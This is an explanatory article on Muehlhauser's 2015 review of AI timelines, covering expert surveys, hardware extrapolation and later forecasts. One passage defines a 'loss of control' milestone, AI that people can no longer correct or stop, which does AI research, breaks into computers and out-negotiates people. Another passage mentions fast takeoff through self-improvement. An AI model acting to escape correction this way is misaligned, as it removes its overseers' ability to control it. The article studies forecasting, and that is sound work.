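# Luke Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review "What Do We Know about AI Timelines?"

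## What the review is and what it tried to forecast

*What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* is a short review of the evidence on when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. "AI timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and published it on 12 October 2015. He looked at surveys of experts, trends in computing hardware and a few weaker kinds of evidence, and concluded that we know "very little" about AI timelines.

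Muehlhauser revised the review three times in 2016. In April he rewrote the section on hardware trends, in May he added one on past forecasts of AI, and in July he corrected a quotation. The section on what to forecast has not changed since the first version.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

Until June 2015, Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on keeping very capable AI systems safe. In his farewell to MIRI's supporters in the *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) announced that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He said he would continue to support MIRI with money and as a close adviser.

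The review first appeared on GiveWell's website because GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were then still in the process of separating into two organisations. In its plans for 2016, Open Philanthropy named the potential risks of advanced AI as a major priority, alongside criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Muehlhauser said his study was meant to inform the investigation of those AI risks. How soon advanced AI might arrive affects what a funder should support. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) quotes the founders of AI Impacts, a forecasting project: "Seven years to prepare is very different from seventy years to prepare." If only seven years were left, for example, it would make little sense to fund the training of students who will do their best work in twenty years.

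Muehlhauser had already written about AI timelines in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), a blog post he wrote just after several journalists had published their own guesses. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his argument. He suspected that surveys of AI experts were of little use, because optimists were more likely to be sampled. Forecasting AI also looked like the kind of task that experts do badly. Hardware trends were not enough to forecast it, since the bottleneck seemed to be software, which tends to improve in jumps that are hard to measure. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI was less than 30 years away, or confident that it was more than a hundred years away.

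The 2015 review reaches much the same conclusion. It is best read as an update by someone with a settled view, though he had come to think that at least one survey deserved some weight.

### How Muehlhauser put it together

Muehlhauser acknowledged that he ran no literature search, because he had followed the field since 2011 and felt he already knew where to find most of the best recent work. Much of it came from AI Impacts, which the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano had founded in 2014, and he said he relied on it heavily. The original version (Muehlhauser 2015) lists 48 sources, of which 22 are AI Impacts pages and several more are by MIRI or Muehlhauser himself.

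Muehlhauser's review is closer to an expert briefing than a literature review. Systematic reviewers state their search terms, databases and inclusion rules so that others can repeat the search. Muehlhauser gave none of these, so if a study is missing, a reader cannot tell whether he considered and rejected it or never saw it. One clear gap is that he cited no studies of automation by labour economists, even though he defined his target in terms of occupations.

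The shortcut probably did less harm here than it would have in a bigger field. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* covers most of the substantial analyses that its compilers knew of. An item qualified if it made a claim about the date and gave some real reasoning for it, which the compilers describe as a fairly low bar. They found 21 items, the oldest from 1970, including Muehlhauser's own 2013 post. Someone who had read this material for four years could plausibly know nearly all of it.

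A more serious worry is how close the author, the sources and the funder stood to one another:

- Grace worked part-time for MIRI, and Christiano often collaborated with it. In January 2015, while Muehlhauser was still in charge, MIRI rebuilt the AI Impacts website with a donation given for that purpose. The project AI Impacts describes MIRI as its home.
- The collection of individual predictions that Muehlhauser used also began at MIRI. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, MIRI commissioned two people, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to gather it. AI Impacts later cleaned it up.
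- Three months before the review came out, Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported two grants: $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. The second grant came out of a contest that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for. Together the two grants covered one part-time researcher until September 2016.

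Muehlhauser, who wrote the review for Open Philanthropy, was the former head of MIRI. He relied mostly on AI Impacts, a project that was based at MIRI and partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Because of these ties, errors would not be independent, and a blind spot shared by this small circle could pass from the dataset to AI Impacts to the review without an outsider checking for it. None of this suggests that anyone distorted a number. Any slant would most likely be toward early dates, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. Muehlhauser's very wide final estimate does not look like the product of such a slant, but his readers had no second, unconnected review to compare it with.

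### Forecasting what machines can do

Muehlhauser chose to forecast what machines will be able to do rather than how they will do it, both because the risks and benefits depend mostly on what machines can do and because capabilities are probably easier to predict over long periods than technical solutions. Economic incentives are tied more strongly to capabilities. For example, one can predict with some confidence how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years, but with much less confidence what kind of chip will provide it. Buyers want cheap computation and do not much care which design provides it, so if one design stalls, they put their money into another.

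The second reason is sound up to a point, but the example is a very favorable one. The price of computation is a single number that people have measured for decades. There was no such record for "able to do most jobs" in 2015, so the forecaster had no trend to extrapolate.

A forecast of when a capability will arrive, without how, also doesn't help a funder decide which kind of AI to prepare for. The founders of AI Impacts noted in the same introductory passage that brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains) would call for different preparations from other kinds of AI.

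### High-level machine intelligence

Muehlhauser took his term for the capability he tried to forecast, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They define HLMI as AI that can do most professions at least as well as a "typical human."

Muehlhauser had already leaned toward a definition by occupation in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), which compared four practical tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older name for roughly the same goal. The easiest was a version of the Turing test, in which a program has to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and images. The second easiest requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and the third requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The hardest was the one he leaned toward, the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one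 of the field's early researchers, which a program passes if it could fully automate economically important jobs.

Muehlhauser wanted a broad test partly because researchers had been wrong about narrow ones before. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, but the chess machines that later beat the best humans could do little else. Muehlhauser suspected that if he had been a scientist in the 1960s, he would have made the same mistake about self-driving cars, because he would not have thought of mapping nearly every road in advance. A machine can do a single task with a trick that works only for that task, but it is much harder to do hundreds of different jobs that way.

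"Most professions" and "typical human" are still loose, so in the 2015 review Muehlhauser tightened them. On his version, a machine counts as an HLMI if:

- it can do 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics currently lists;
- in each of them it performs at least as well as the median-skilled person in that paid job;
- it needs no more than 6 months of training;
- it costs no more than 10,000 times as much as the human worker.

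The 95% threshold counts occupations regardless of how many people work in them, so a rare trade weighs as much as retail sales. It allows for a few jobs that machines may never do well, or that customers want a human to do. But the list includes roofers and nurses, so a brilliant system that couldn't control a capable robot body would fail. The word "currently" fixes the list to today's jobs. This avoids a problem Nilsson had noticed, which is that many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did, and a test based on whatever jobs exist at the time would keep changing.

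The system must be as skilled as an ordinary professional, who is well above a random member of the public and well below the best in the trade. The limit on training time excludes a system that engineers have to rebuild over many years for each new job. This limit is the vaguest of the four conditions because Muehlhauser did not say whether a system may practise in thousands of copies at once, which can fit centuries of experience into six months.

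The definition also sets no limit on cost. If a worker costs $50,000 a year, a machine that does the same job for $500 million a year still qualifies. The definition therefore picks out the moment when somebody could first demonstrate such a machine, perhaps in a single laboratory, and ordinary employers might notice no effect for a long time afterwards. How long depends on how fast the price falls. If it halved every year, it would take a little over 13 years to fall from $500 million to $50,000.

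Muehlhauser presented these numbers as adjustable and sketched two other settings for people with other interests.

| | HLMI | Variant for effects on jobs | Variant for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of the US list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis |
| Skill to match | Median worker | Median worker | 90th-percentile worker |
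| Training time | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Cost | Up to 10,000 times human cost | Human cost | Any |

The jobs variant is easier than HLMI in two respects, because it covers fewer occupations and allows more training. It is far harder in a third, because a machine must be as cheap as the worker it replaces. It could therefore come before or after HLMI, depending on whether machines take longer to master the last quarter of occupations than their price takes to fall 10,000-fold.

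Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The relevant test is whether a machine can do AI research, break into computers and out-negotiate people at the level of a strong professional. Physical skills such as roofing are irrelevant. Cost doesn't matter either, because one such system might be enough, and a government or a large company could pay for it. This milestone could arrive many years before HLMI if physical work turns out to be slower to automate. It is also the milestone closest to the risks that Open Philanthropy was investigating, so it is a little odd that Muehlhauser gave it one sentence and spent the rest of the review on HLMI. He probably did so because the existing forecasts were about HLMI or something like it.

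A later paper, *Position* (2023), keeps part of this scheme in its proposed "Levels of AGI". It grades systems by depth of performance and breadth of abilities, which correspond to Muehlhauser's skill and occupation settings. Neither axis covers training time or cost, which account for much of the difference between his three milestones.

### Why the milestone arrives late

Muehlhauser warned that, under any definition of this kind, a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on the list will probably already be vastly better than humans at many or most of the others. Computers were already far beyond people at some tasks in 2013 and far behind at others, and each ability improves at its own rate. Grace had drawn this as a spider chart, with one spoke for each ability. A test that requires 95% of occupations depends on the abilities that improve most slowly, and the others keep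 improving while those catch up, so "human-level AI" in this sense would never have a profile of strengths much like a human's.

Muehlhauser therefore thought that progress may seem to "woosh" past most such milestones. If machines become good at AI research early on, they can speed up their own improvement and reach human level in the remaining occupations in quick succession. The milestones would go by more slowly if the skills that matter most for self-improvement were the last to reach human level, since machines would not get this boost beforehand. Even then, a "fast takeoff", a very rapid climb from human level to far above it, could still follow.

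Muehlhauser took no side on whether takeoff would be fast or slow. He pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, for the fast view and to Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, for the slow one. Grace asked how long it would take to get from an AI of ordinary human ability to one of Einstein's ability. People often argue from the small differences in size between human brains that it would not take long at all, but Grace found that this argument does not work in any straightforward way.

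If the dangerous abilities arrive before HLMI, a funder who plans around an HLMI date will overestimate the time left to prepare, and nobody in 2015 could say by how much.

The forecasts Muehlhauser used were far less exact than his definition. He complained that forecasters rarely specified the level of capability they had in mind, and that some of them might have been predicting radically different things. Later evidence suggests he was right to worry. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, a summary of published forecasts, reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave even odds of machines that can do all tasks by 2047 and of the automation of all occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years between two questions that sound nearly alike. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, on whom Muehlhauser relied most, had seen only the one-line definition, without his four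 numbers.

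## Weighing the expert surveys

Muehlhauser relied mainly on a single survey because he had found fault with nearly all the others. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) covers twelve, and he objected to most of them on one of three grounds:

- Most of the respondents were not AI scientists. In 2005, for example, Bainbridge surveyed 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology and related fields, few of whom worked in AI. Their median date for human-level AI was 2085.
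- Most of the respondents were enthusiasts. The 21 people who answered a survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence had come to discuss how to build it. Their median date for even odds was 2040.
- Nobody had chosen the respondents by an objective rule. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come in the past 20 years. At the pace they described, most subfields would need more than 200 years to reach human level.

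These faults do not all push the dates in the same direction. Muehlhauser's two examples of the third fault were Hanson's poll and AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, and both groups were very sceptical. Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the AI@50 results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. When participants gave the earliest time that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 answers were "never" and another 41% were "more than 50 years". That ability is a harder target than HLMI, but Muehlhauser removed sceptics as well as enthusiasts by leaving out such polls.

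TOP100 passed because researchers' views on HLMI did not affect whether they made the list. In May 2013 Müller and Bostrom took the top AI authors by citations from Microsoft Academic Search, removed those who had died, and added names until they had 100 again. Because they counted citations from all years, the list favoured long careers, and its members were older and more senior than the average academic.

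Muehlhauser called TOP100 the only survey without any of the three faults, but the survey of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) seems to avoid them too. EETN admits only published AI researchers, and Müller and Bostrom wrote to all of its roughly 250 members. Only 26 answered, which is a good reason to give their answers less weight. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was the same as TOP100's.

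### What Müller and Bostrom did

Müller and Bostrom sent one short online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, with up to two reminders. After defining HLMI in one line, they told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents then gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, choosing any year from 2012 to 5000 or "never".

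| Group | Who they were | Answers | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
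| TOP100 | Most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which differ from Muehlhauser's. These match the medians for all four groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row. Muehlhauser used the correct figures, though he took much else from AI Impacts. The wrong ones would have made his main date ten years earlier.

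The TOP100 means were much later than the medians, at 2034, 2072 and 2168. The answers were widely spread, with standard deviations of 33, 110 and 342 years. A few people gave very distant years, which pulled the means up because nobody could offset them by answering with a year before 2012.

### What 29 answers can support

The standard error of a mean is roughly how far it would move if one drew another sample of the same size. For the mean 50% date, it is 110 divided by the square root of 29, or about 20 years. If one respondent had written 2500 instead of 2100, the mean would have moved by 14 years. The median is much steadier, so Muehlhauser was right to draw his conclusion from it.

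Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. This hardly matters at the 50% level, where 7 of the 170 respondents across all groups answered "never", but at the 90% level 28 did, or about one in six. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 falls at about the 60th percentile of those who named a year, so the reported 90% median of 2075 is somewhat too early.

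A bigger problem is the 71 researchers on the TOP100 list who did not reply. Müller and Bostrom wrote in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered. They also mentioned that the answers would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and this may have put sceptics off. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused to fill in "such a biased questionnaire".

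To check for selection bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of the TOP100 non-respondents at random and emailed them again to urge them to respond. Two did, and both expected HLMI earlier than the group's mean and median. Muehlhauser (2015) took this as some evidence that the survey was not strongly biased toward early dates. That evidence is very weak, because the other 15 still did not reply, and people like Dreyfus are the least likely to answer a second request. If 51 of the 71 non-respondents had thought that HLMI would never have an even chance of existing, the median for the whole list would have been "never".

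The median 10% date is also easy to misread. It is the year by which half of the respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance. That differs from the year by which the group as a whole gives it a 10% chance, if one treats every expert as equally credible and averages their probabilities. Suppose three experts give HLMI these chances of existing:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 30% | 50% |
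| Expert B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Expert C | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 10% | 20% |

Expert C reaches 10% only in 2060, so the three 10% dates are 2020, 2030 and 2060, with a median of 2030. But the average probability reaches 10% in 2025 and 20% by 2030. One confident expert can pull the average's 10% date forward, and one doubter can push its 90% date back. The real respondents disagreed widely, so their pooled forecast was probably a good deal wider than the span between the medians of 2024 and 2070. This matters to a funder worried about early arrival, because the pooled chance of HLMI by 2024 was higher than it appears from a quick reading of the table.

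### Other reasons for doubt

Muehlhauser had several further worries, many of which he shared with Grace.

Muehlhauser complained that forecasters rarely say exactly what they are forecasting. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, noted that some people have in mind a near-perfect replica of a human and others software that can undercut a human at work, and that some mean AI at the cost of a human and others AI at any cost. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should perhaps have explained whether "most professions" meant most existing professions or the professions that most people work in.

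People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field. The table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The AGI group's median 50% date is ten years earlier than the TOP100 group's, which is a small difference compared with the spread inside each group. But the TOP100 group had also chosen AI as a career, so this comparison cannot detect optimism that all AI researchers share.

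Predictions of early dates may also be more likely to be published. This affects collections of individual predictions more than surveys, since a surveyor publishes everyone's answer. The effect is probably modest, because Grace found that individual predictions made since 2000 had a median of 2042, within the 2040 to 2050 range of recent surveys.

Experts are also likely to be bad at predicting when HLMI will arrive. People usually get good at a kind of judgement by making it many times and finding out soon afterwards whether they were right. A researcher who predicts HLMI for 2050 gets no such feedback. Muehlhauser also cited Mullins's review of past technology forecasts, which supported this worry. The experts' predictions span about a century, so many must be wrong, though Grace pointed out that the overall distribution could still be informative.

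Muehlhauser suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon when nobody can see a clear path, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless one has a specific obstacle in mind. From Grace's chart of past predictions, he estimated by eye that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. If he was right, a median of 2050 may mostly reflect what sounded reasonable in 2013 rather than knowledge of AI. He suggested collecting old forecasts of other technologies, such as spaceflight and quantum computers, to see whether they follow the same pattern.

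### The July 2016 correction

Muehlhauser had quoted Grace's list of common complaints about AI forecasts, including that experts and novices make the same predictions. In July 2016 he replaced that complaint with an ellipsis and explained the change in a footnote.

The claim came from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which analysed 95 predictions and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace checked their public data in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and found no column that recorded who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one of them, for "expert authority", marked 62 predictions. That matched the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala had reported, and the remaining 33 matched their number of non-experts. Somebody had misread the column as a record of who was an expert,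 so people such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared on both sides of the comparison.

Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction but argued that the paper's broader case against expert timelines still held. He noted that experts disagreed widely, many old predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that expertise would be hard to develop in this area. His argument seems right. For his own argument, Muehlhauser cited the paper's table on expert performance, which the error did not affect.

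Experts and others do seem to give different dates. For Grace's post, Armstrong re-sorted the same predictions by group. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. But in a 2017 survey by Walsh, which AI Impacts later added to its list, experts gave later dates than non-experts. The median 50% date was 2061 for the 200 AI experts and 2039 for the 548 non-experts. The correction removed a bad argument against listening to experts, but it didn't supply a good argument for listening to them, and neither result shows that they are more accurate.

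### Why the surveys still counted

Muehlhauser still thought that expert judgements "provide some information". Experts could have widely agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, but they did not.

This argument is modest but fairly good. If AI researchers knew of an obstacle that would obviously take a century to overcome, most of them would presumably have said so. Their failure to agree on this makes it harder for a funder to dismiss HLMI within a few decades, though it gives little reason to prefer 2050 to 2035 or 2080. The argument also depends on which researchers are surveyed. At AI@50, four in five answers were "more than 50 years" or "never", which is much closer to the consensus that Muehlhauser said did not exist. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions, and Muehlhauser used their results in roughly that way.

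### The repeats he asked for

Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the TOP100 survey every three to five years, with a higher response rate and perhaps 300 researchers. Grace and AI Impacts later ran similar but larger surveys, writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of those two rounds and compares them with the 2016 results.

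| Year | Answers | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

"All tasks" is Grace and colleagues' version of HLMI, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder standard to meet than Müller and Bostrom's. Grace and colleagues also pooled the answers differently, fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves, as in the three-expert example above. Their date of 2047 is therefore not directly comparable with TOP100's 2050.

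The larger samples nearly eliminate chance as a problem. The response rates are even lower than in TOP100, but Grace and colleagues did more to address selection bias. They paid people to take part, revealed little about the topic beforehand, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

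The surveys mostly showed how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Neither Grace and colleagues nor *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, could find a clear reason for it. Another change of wording also made a large difference in 2023, when people who named the year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

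These survey results fit Muehlhauser's suspicion about "10 to 50 years". The median was 37 years away in TOP100, and the all-tasks date was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, all within his range. The dates for all occupations were 93 to 142 years away. Before giving those, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and then name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a specific obstacle in mind, which is when Muehlhauser expected people to give dates more than 50 years away. However, Grace and colleagues did not design their surveys to test his idea, and other differences between the questions may explain the gap.

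Opinions also moved quickly. The all-tasks date barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers who had also answered in 2016 had moved their 50% date later, from 2062 to 2076. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods that a fourth round took place in 2024, with results "coming soon".

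Muehlhauser's other request was for a Delphi-style panel, in which experts see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. He wanted to bring together people who had thought about timelines for years, such as those at MIRI, and AI scientists who had given very different answers but never specialised in the question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, comes fairly close. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three rounds.

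Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the AGI dates the panel gave in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. Compared with Muehlhauser's HLMI, this definition leaves out physical work but requires more skill and a far lower cost. The median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

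These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date for even odds would be in the late 2050s. The institute also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it actually arrives. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal objected to an earlier question because it too asked for predictions of other people's opinions, and the institute revised its report.

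The panel may be underestimating near-term AI progress. In the same round, the experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

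Short-term results like this may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025.

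## Weighing hardware trends, missing abilities and past forecasts

The review of past technology forecasts that had made Muehlhauser doubt experts also gave him a reason to look at trends. Carie Mullins's team, working for the US Department of Defense, collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them against what later happened. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded more often than those that relied on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Muehlhauser therefore asked when HLMI would arrive, judging by quantitative trends.

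In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. A funder mostly needs the date, so this finding favours extrapolating trends. But with no record of progress toward HLMI, forecasters had to extrapolate something else, usually the price of computing, and assume that HLMI would follow. Albright (2002) judged about 80% of a set of old forecasts about computers and communications correct, against less than 50% in other fields, and attributed that accuracy to steady trends already visible in 1967. This result is a good reason to trust forecasts of computing prices, but it isn't evidence that cheaper computing will lead to HLMI.

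Muehlhauser later weakened his own case for extrapolating trends in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead, commissioned a follow-up study from Mullins, and concluded that one can learn little from such records. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. He also found the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used as a baseline unconvincing, and without a good baseline nobody can tell hard forecasts from easy ones. People who extrapolate data tend to forecast things that have good data, and those may be easier to predict, which may partly explain why extrapolation beat expert judgment.

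### Extrapolating the price of a brain

Hardware extrapolation means estimating the brain's computing power and projecting when machines of that power become affordable. Muehlhauser took his examples from Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, who worked in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at 100 trillion instructions per second. Grace converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second, a standard measure of computing speed).
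2. Multiply by the price. In 2015, one FLOPS for one hour cost about $10⁻¹³, so Moravec's brain cost about $3 an hour.
3. Pick a price at which the machine could compete with a person. Grace used $100 an hour.
4. If the machine still costs more than that, project the price forward. Grace estimated that it fell tenfold about every four years.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Computing at their lowest estimate, 10¹⁸ FLOPS, cost about $100,000 an hour in 2015. The price would have to fall tenfold three times to reach $100 an hour. At four years for each tenfold fall, that would take 12 years, until 2027.

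| Estimate of the brain | Computing power | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS | $3 | About 2009 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ FLOPS | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, low | 10¹⁸ FLOPS | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, middle | 10²² FLOPS | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, high | 10²⁵ FLOPS | $1 trillion | 2055 |

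A month later, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) used a different measure, how fast information moves inside a computer. By that measure, hardware matching a brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and the price would fall to $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029.

A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only four years, but the estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. The dates also depend heavily on how fast prices fall. If a tenfold drop took eight years instead of four, Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 2027 to 2055 would become 2039 to 2095.

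### Why Muehlhauser gave the trends little weight

Muehlhauser raised four objections to the method:

- We don't know how much computation the brain does.
- The brain doesn't work much like today's computers.
- Good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and a lot of hardware can make up for crude algorithms. HLMI could therefore come well before or well after computers match the brain.
- Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survives outdoors and finds its own energy. Forecasters who added extra years for software seemed to take the number from their gut.

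The last objection is the most serious, as Moravec's figure shows. Grace remarked that if the figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". We were not, so either the brain does far more computing than Moravec thought or hardware is not enough. AI Impacts treats the possibility that computers have already passed the brain in computing power as some evidence against hardware being so important, but still thinks the hardware estimates together make an early date more likely.

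Muehlhauser found it "a bit interesting" that the extrapolations agreed so closely with expert opinion. He warned that experts may have taken their dates from the extrapolations, since Moravec's and Kurzweil's had been well known for years. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), published some 15 years before the TOP100 survey, predicted cheap machines of sufficient power in the 2020s. If respondents had this in mind and added a few decades for software, their median of 2050 is not independent evidence. Even if it were independent, the agreement would be unimpressive, because nearly any date in the first half of the century falls within the table's range.

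Muehlhauser became more dismissive of hardware extrapolation between the two versions of this section. In October 2015, he wrote that most people who tried it found that $1 million would buy human-level hardware sometime between a few years before 2015 and about 2055. He listed the same four objections but didn't say how much weight the method deserved. In April 2016, he wrote that he was inclined to give it "very little weight" and called it "of very limited usefulness". He also added an argument that hardware and software are hard to separate. Deep learning had advanced because certain algorithms suited graphics chips that engineers had built for other purposes, so nobody could say how much of the progress was due to the chips. A trend in operations per second doesn't capture advances of that kind.

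Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy enough hardware between 2019 and 2044 based on supercomputer prices, or between 2042 and 2087 based on retail prices. Muehlhauser counted only the first range in October and quoted only the second in April, without explaining the switch. Both versions cite hardware trends and surveys as weak evidence for HLMI this century, and both give a final interval of 10 to 120 years, so the trends probably never had much influence on his estimate.

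### Listing what AI still lacks

Muehlhauser's next method estimates only the earliest date HLMI might arrive. The forecaster lists the abilities that AI lacks, imagines the shortest path to acquiring them all, and guesses how long it would take. For example, a forecaster might say that HLMI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logical reasoning with statistical learning, and that nobody is close to any of these, so HLMI is at least 20 years away.

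Muehlhauser had not seen anyone base such estimates on much more than intuition. Even so, this kind of estimate was part of his reasoning when he wrote that he could "confidently predict we won't have HLMI in 10 years."

The prediction came due in October 2025 and was right. HLMI still doesn't exist in December 2026, but his four conditions have fared very differently:

- **Cost.** This condition is no longer an obstacle for work on a computer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the bill for finishing that puzzle game at $571, or about $24 an hour. Muehlhauser would have allowed 10,000 times a human wage.
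- **Training time.** General-purpose models can start on much office work from written instructions, so six months is usually plenty. It is less clear how long a robot would need to learn a trade.
- **Skill.** Models meet this condition for many separate tasks but not for most whole jobs. GDPval is a test that OpenAI built from realistic tasks in a wide range of US jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2, by now an old model, reached parity with industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. On software, METR had measured success on tasks of about three hours by May 2026. Complete projects are harder. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings in April that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, though newer models have probably narrowed that gap.
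- **Range of occupations.** This is the condition furthest from being met, because many occupations on the US list involve physical work. Robots' understanding of what they see is improving. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, the best of ten models answered 98% of one small set of spatial questions correctly and 77% of another. But a roofer also has to climb, lift and nail, and no robot can yet replace a median roofer or nurse.

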